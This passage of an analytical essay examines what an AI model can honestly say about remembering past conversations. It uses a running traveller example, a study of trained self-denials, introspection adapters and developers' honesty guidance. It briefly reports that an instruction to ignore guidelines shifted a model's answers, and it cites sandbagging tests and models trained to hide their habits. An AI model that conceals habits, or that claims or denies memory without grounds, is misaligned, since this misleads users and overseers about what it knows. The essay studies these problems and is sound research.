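|---|---|---|
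| A related word | 49% | 52% |
| A rhyme | 11% | 45% |

The model often answered with a word that was strongly associated with the hint but not on the list. Chauvet concludes that language models are poor at keeping track of where information came from. The test is weak evidence for that, because it used only 16 words and one old model. That model had also failed to supply correct rhymes when Chauvet was preparing the test, so its low score with rhymes may reflect poor knowledge of how words sound. But the whole list was in the chat each time, so having an event in the context did not guarantee that the model would use it.

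Li and Li's proposal also has to distinguish between saved notes and the user's own messages in the context. If the product saves a note in March about Lisbon and adds it to Ana's prompt in October, the note is in the context, just as her messages are. But the October instance was not there when she first mentioned Lisbon, and it reads the note much as the student reads the marks on his palm.

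## What a model can honestly say about past interactions

When Ana asks the assistant in October whether it remembers her, it has to answer, even though philosophers disagree about what remembering requires. An honest answer should be true, the speaker should have grounds for it, and it should not mislead the hearer. A model has grounds for an answer if the answer depends on evidence, such as a saved note or a trace in the weights, and would probably have been different without that evidence.

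"I remember you" can fail any one of these demands while meeting the other two. Take "remember" loosely, to mean that the assistant has information from an earlier conversation with the person. (On the causal theory of memory, the sentence would be false in all the cases below.)

Suppose a colleague used Ana's account in March to talk to the assistant about a trip, and the product saved a note about it under Ana's name. In October the assistant reads the note and tells Ana that it remembers her. The note gives it good reason to say so, but the claim is false because Ana and the assistant have never talked. Ana knows this, so the claim doesn't mislead her.

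Now suppose Ana did have the conversation, and it left a trace that would let the assistant describe her trip. But the assistant tells everyone who asks that it remembers them. Its claim to Ana is true, and she draws no false conclusion from it, but the assistant had no grounds for making it.

Or suppose the product saved an accurate note with Ana's name and destination. "I remember you" is then true and well grounded, but it still misleads her. In March Ana also mentioned that she cannot travel overnight, and this isn't in the note. She assumes the assistant knows, doesn't repeat it, and gets a plan with a night train.

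*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 account of how its Claude models should behave, similarly requires Claude to be truthful, calibrated and non-deceptive. It lists technically true statements and misleading implicature among the ways to deceive. But its standard of truthfulness is that Claude sincerely asserts only what it believes, and the assistant with the colleague's note would meet that standard. Its rule against deception covers attempts to create false impressions, so the assistant that misled Ana by accident might also pass. Ana needs the stricter versions because she will plan a journey around the answer.

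### Five sentences Ana might hear

The sentences below run from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Sentence | What must hold of the weights | What the report needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Conversations like yours may have shaped my training." | The company may have trained this version, or one it descends from, on similar chats | General knowledge of the company's practice |
| "The company trained me on our conversation." | The training data included a record of the March chat | A training record that the company can link to Ana |
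| "Our conversation changed how I answer travellers." | Without the chat, the weights would produce different answers | A comparison with models trained without it |
| "I know from my training that your airline cancelled your flight to Lisbon." | They hold a trace of the chat that the model can report | An answer that comes from the trace, not from Ana's question, a note or a guess, and a reason to think she was the traveller |
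| "I remember our talk in March." | The trace also carries the date and the fact that this was a conversation with Ana, and meets any further requirements of remembering | An answer that depends on all of this, and a way to rule out an invented conversation |

Almost any consumer chatbot could truthfully tell Ana that conversations like hers may have shaped its training. If she had opted out, this could still mislead her, because she would naturally assume that her own conversations were included.

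A model that says "The company trained me on our conversation" cannot establish this from its weights, although the claim sounds more modest than a claim to remember. An invented transcript with the same words would have left the same weights, so the evidence has to come from the company's records. Even if the records show that the conversation was used in training, it may not have changed the weights, for instance if every sampled reply earned the same reward.

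To support the claim that Ana's conversation changed how the assistant answers travellers, the company would have to repeat the training without it. Because hers was one chat among millions, the company would probably find no measurable difference. It could much more easily show that *many* travellers' conversations had changed the answers.

A model might be able to state from its weights that an airline cancelled a flight to Lisbon, but it would still need a reason to say "your flight" to Ana. If the company removed her name before training, the only link may be her own statement that she was the traveller. The model would also need a date to say that it remembers their talk in March, and the signs of training order that researchers have found in weights are far too imprecise to supply one. Current evidence doesn't support the claim to remember that talk for any trace in the weights.

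If the assistant knows about the cancellation from Ana's chat, then the chat has changed at least one of its answers, and the company must have trained on it. But proof that the company trained on her chat would not show that the assistant knows anything about her trip.

### The opposite error

An assistant can also claim too little. "Nothing from past chats affects me" is false if the company trained the model on such chats and the training changed its replies, as such training is normally meant to do. The programmers who accepted or rejected Cursor's suggestions affected what its later models suggested, even though those models could not name any of those programmers.

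An assistant can easily make the mistake of saying that past chats have no effect on it, because several similar statements are often true. The weights don't change while Ana is chatting, the prompt may contain nothing from her earlier chats, and the assistant may be unable to recall any of them. None of these facts rules out an effect. Without records or tests, the assistant doesn't even have grounds for the narrower claim "Your March chat does not affect me", though that may be close to the truth.

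According to Lin, people who wrongly believe that a chatbot remembers everything about them may trust it too much when it appears to have learned from a chat, while people who wrongly believe it remembers nothing may design systems on the assumption that no information persists. The second belief is also a privacy risk for Ana, who might type in her passport number because she thinks everything disappears when she closes the window.

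A better answer would be, "I can't recall an earlier conversation with you. The company that made me may have used past chats to train me." This distinguishes recalling a conversation from being influenced by it through training. The first sentence is true only if the product has not put notes from an earlier conversation in the prompt.

### Where a model's statements about itself come from

An assistant that denies having a memory may have no better grounds than one that claims to have one. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, argues that a model's statement about its own inner states is evidence that the statement is true only if "I" refers to the system producing it (the reference condition) and the reported state helps produce the report (the causation condition). A recording of a voice saying "it is raining" gives no information about today's weather, even if it is raining, because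 today's weather had no part in producing the words.

Šekrst's method for studying models' claims about consciousness would also suit claims about memory. She gave the same 40 test items to two small open models at 66 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during pretraining. Pythia-410M was trained on text collected before chatbot transcripts were common, and OLMo 2 1B on more recent text that included some. She also tested OLMo after each later stage of training and counted how often certain phrases occurred in the training data.

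Before chat training, the models hardly ever spoke as AI systems. Pythia described itself as one in 62 of 42,500 continuations, and Šekrst judged all 62 accidental. When the OLMo base model did so, it was continuing a story about a chatbot in 74 per cent of cases.

She had predicted that OLMo would pick up the familiar denial from web text, but its tendency to produce the denial stayed flat over four trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens of sample dialogues then raised the probability that the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have" would be "feelings" from 0.0013 to 0.25. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in her sample of the web text and about 2,664 times per billion in the dialogues.

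Among the phrases Šekrst counted, "I don't have access" is the closest to a denial of memory. It occurs about 100 times per billion tokens in the web text, 729 in the sample dialogues and 1,489 in the data used to train the model on people's preferences. She did not separately count the uses that refer to past conversations. Still, if an assistant tells Ana that it doesn't have access to earlier chats, it may be repeating a stock phrase from its training without checking anything.

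The finished OLMo model's answers depended heavily on how she put the question. She asked for 25 answers to each version:

| Request | Claimed to be conscious | Denied it |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you conscious?" | 2 | 23 |
| The same question, with one word requested and hedging forbidden | 9 | 15 |
| An instruction to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly | 19 | 6 |

The format also affected how often the model referred to itself as an AI. When Šekrst removed the markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the share of continuations with such references fell from 33.8 to 5.2 per cent.

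She concludes that the denials are no better as evidence than the claims. For a report to count as evidence, she requires that it stay the same when the framing changes, even if the question contains a false premise, and that "I" refer to the same system throughout. If a stage of training made the report's wording the model's default, researchers must also identify the reported state without relying on the report, and show that changing the state changes the report while the prompt stays the same.

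These results come from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. A large commercial assistant may be steadier, but that steadiness could also be a product of training. A trained denial can still be accurate. If a product never shows the model earlier chats, the company can train the model to tell users so. If the company later adds saved notes without changing the training, the denial becomes wrong.

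### Whether trained introspection could meet the conditions

Introspection adapters and the Reader do better on causation than these trained denials. Researchers choose each weight update, so they know what it is without relying on the model's report, and swapping updates changes the answer or at least its probability. This is close to the test Šekrst asks for. She accepts a related experiment by Lindsey as a genuine but limited success. Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activations, and under favourable conditions the model reported the concept about 20 per cent of the time, with almost no false reports.

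The other requirements are harder to meet. If an adapter reports a habit the model doesn't have, perhaps because the question implied one, its answers may change when the question is framed differently. It is also unclear whether "I" refers to the fine-tuned model alone or to the model together with its adapter.

Researchers could make two versions of Ana's transcript, identical except that the destination is Lisbon in one and Oslo in the other. They could train one copy of the model on each version, then ask both copies the same question without mentioning a city. If each copy reliably named the city in its transcript, the answer would depend on the trace and would be evidence about the copy's training text. Trained introspection could therefore meet the causation condition for a statement about the weights. For a statement about what happened in March, someone would also have to show that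 the transcript was real.

### What a claim of memory is worth

A model that sometimes reports correctly can still be unreliable if it makes the same report when there is nothing to report. In the sandbagging test of introspection adapters, models made the claim in 33.0 per cent of answers when it was true and 15.8 per cent when it was false. These rates are for reports of habits, not conversations, so they shouldn't be expected to hold for memory claims, but they can illustrate how the calculation works.

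Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant whether it learned from their earlier chat, and the company had trained on the chats of 100 of them. At these rates, the assistant would say yes to 33 of those 100 and to about 142 of the other 900. Only 33 of the 175 people who heard yes would have heard the truth. In symbols, with T for "the company trained on this person's chat",

P(T | yes) = (0.10 × 0.330) / (0.10 × 0.330 + 0.90 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19

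A yes therefore raises the probability from 10 per cent to about 19 per cent. A no lowers it only to about 8 per cent, so a denial should not reassure Ana much either.

A second yes would raise the probability to about 33 per cent if it were independent of the first. But asking again helps less than that, because both answers come from the same weights, and a model inclined to claim a memory it doesn't have will probably do so again. A single yes would raise the probability from 10 to 90 per cent only if it were 81 times as common in true cases as in false ones. If the model says yes in 33.0 per cent of true cases, it could do so in no more than about 0.4 per cent of false ones.

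Specific content can be much stronger evidence. Suppose the assistant could produce Ana's six-character booking code from its training data in only one case out of 100, and otherwise had to guess at random. The code would be about 22 million times as likely to appear if the company had trained on it than if it had not. Ana would have excellent evidence that the code had reached the system somehow, and the words "I remember" would add almost nothing to it. But a saved note could explain the code as well as a trace in the weights could.

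Without the code, she can check by asking about a trip that never happened. If the assistant also claims to remember her cancelled flight to Oslo, she should give no weight to what it says about Lisbon.

### What developers' guidance asks for

Anthropic's constitution says that Claude "can lack persistent memory" and may be uncertain whether its introspective reports reflect what happens inside it. It encourages Claude to explore what memory and continuity mean for an entity like itself, without assuming that its experience must match a human's. Claude is therefore free to discuss whether a trace in its weights is a kind of memory, but the constitution's rules on honesty are more useful for deciding what to tell Ana about her flight.

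The constitution also raises the question of how Claude should feel about "losing memory at the end of a conversation". That phrase is accurate about recall in a product without saved notes. On its own, though, it could mislead readers about whether a conversation can influence later models, since Anthropic trains them on the chats of users who allow it.

An airline that builds its own assistant on Claude can instruct it not to discuss certain subjects, but cannot have it give false information that could deceive the user. So the assistant could decline to talk about training data, but it should not tell Ana that nobody trains on her chats if somebody does. The honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, so the assistant would not be lying if Ana asked it to play an old friend in a story and it said "I remember you."

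OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *Model Release Notes* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an 18 August update that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes are relevant to a question such as "What did you suggest when we talked about Lisbon?", which assumes a conversation that the assistant may be unable to check.

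OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) cannot settle such a question alone, because the right answer depends on how the product works. In a podcast interview, OpenAI staff named memory as one of the product features that the Spec does not cover. The Spec encourages, but does not require, companies that build on OpenAI's models to follow its principle that customisation should never override the more important rules.

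Published guidance also describes what developers want, which may differ from what their models do. Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to its constitution. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's Model Spec a "north star" and says the company is still working to bring its systems closer to it. The paper also introduces tests of how well models follow the Spec. Because the Spec covers many subjects, a good overall score on these tests would not show that a model answers questions about memory correctly.

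### Denial, hedging and records

A company could train its assistant to deny all memory of past conversations. If the product saves no notes, the denial would nearly always be correct about recall. It would also keep the assistant from inventing a shared past to please a user, and make it less likely to reveal one user's story to another, since the same weights serve both.

An assistant trained to flatly deny remembering past chats would do so whether or not the denial was true. If a model did retain something from Ana's chat, this training would hide the trace without removing it, as happened when researchers trained models not to admit their habits. Diacoumis raises a similar concern about consciousness in *James Diacoumis's Shortform*. He welcomes a change in the Model Spec from categorical denial to expressing uncertainty, partly because training a model to deny experiences it might have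 could teach it to be untruthful. The case against denying that past interactions influenced a model is stronger, because anyone with the training records can show that such a denial is false.

An assistant can avoid this problem by hedging. If it says that it cannot recall earlier chats but that the company may have trained on them, it claims no more than it has grounds for. This seems the best default for an assistant that has only its weights and general knowledge of the company's practice. But every user gets the same answer, so Ana learns nothing about her own case. Šekrst points out that hedging can be as much a trained policy as denial. Hedging can also become an excuse for not finding out. If the company's records show that Ana opted out before March, saying "may" misleads her, even though the assistant has no access to those records. Anthropic's constitution treats deliberately vague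 answers as dishonest when they are meant to avoid controversy or placate people.

The company could instead let the assistant look up training records. It might then tell Ana: "The company's records show that it used your conversation of 3 March to train this version. I can't recall the conversation itself." Someone who had opted out would get a different answer, and an auditor could check Ana's. Lin recommends designing explicit memory layers that people can audit, in the weights as well as in the context and external storage. The training record would show only that the company had used the chat, not that the chat had changed any answer, so the assistant would still need to avoid saying "I remember".

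The best objection to using records is that they could make Ana's data less private. To tell Ana whether it used her conversation, a company would have to keep her chats linked to her account, though it might otherwise remove that link before reviewers see the chats. The company might reduce the risk by giving her a random receipt number at the end of each chat and storing the number with any training example made from that chat, but not with her account. Only someone with the receipt could then ask about the chat. But Ana would have to keep the number from March to October and trust the company to attach it to every version of her conversation used in training.
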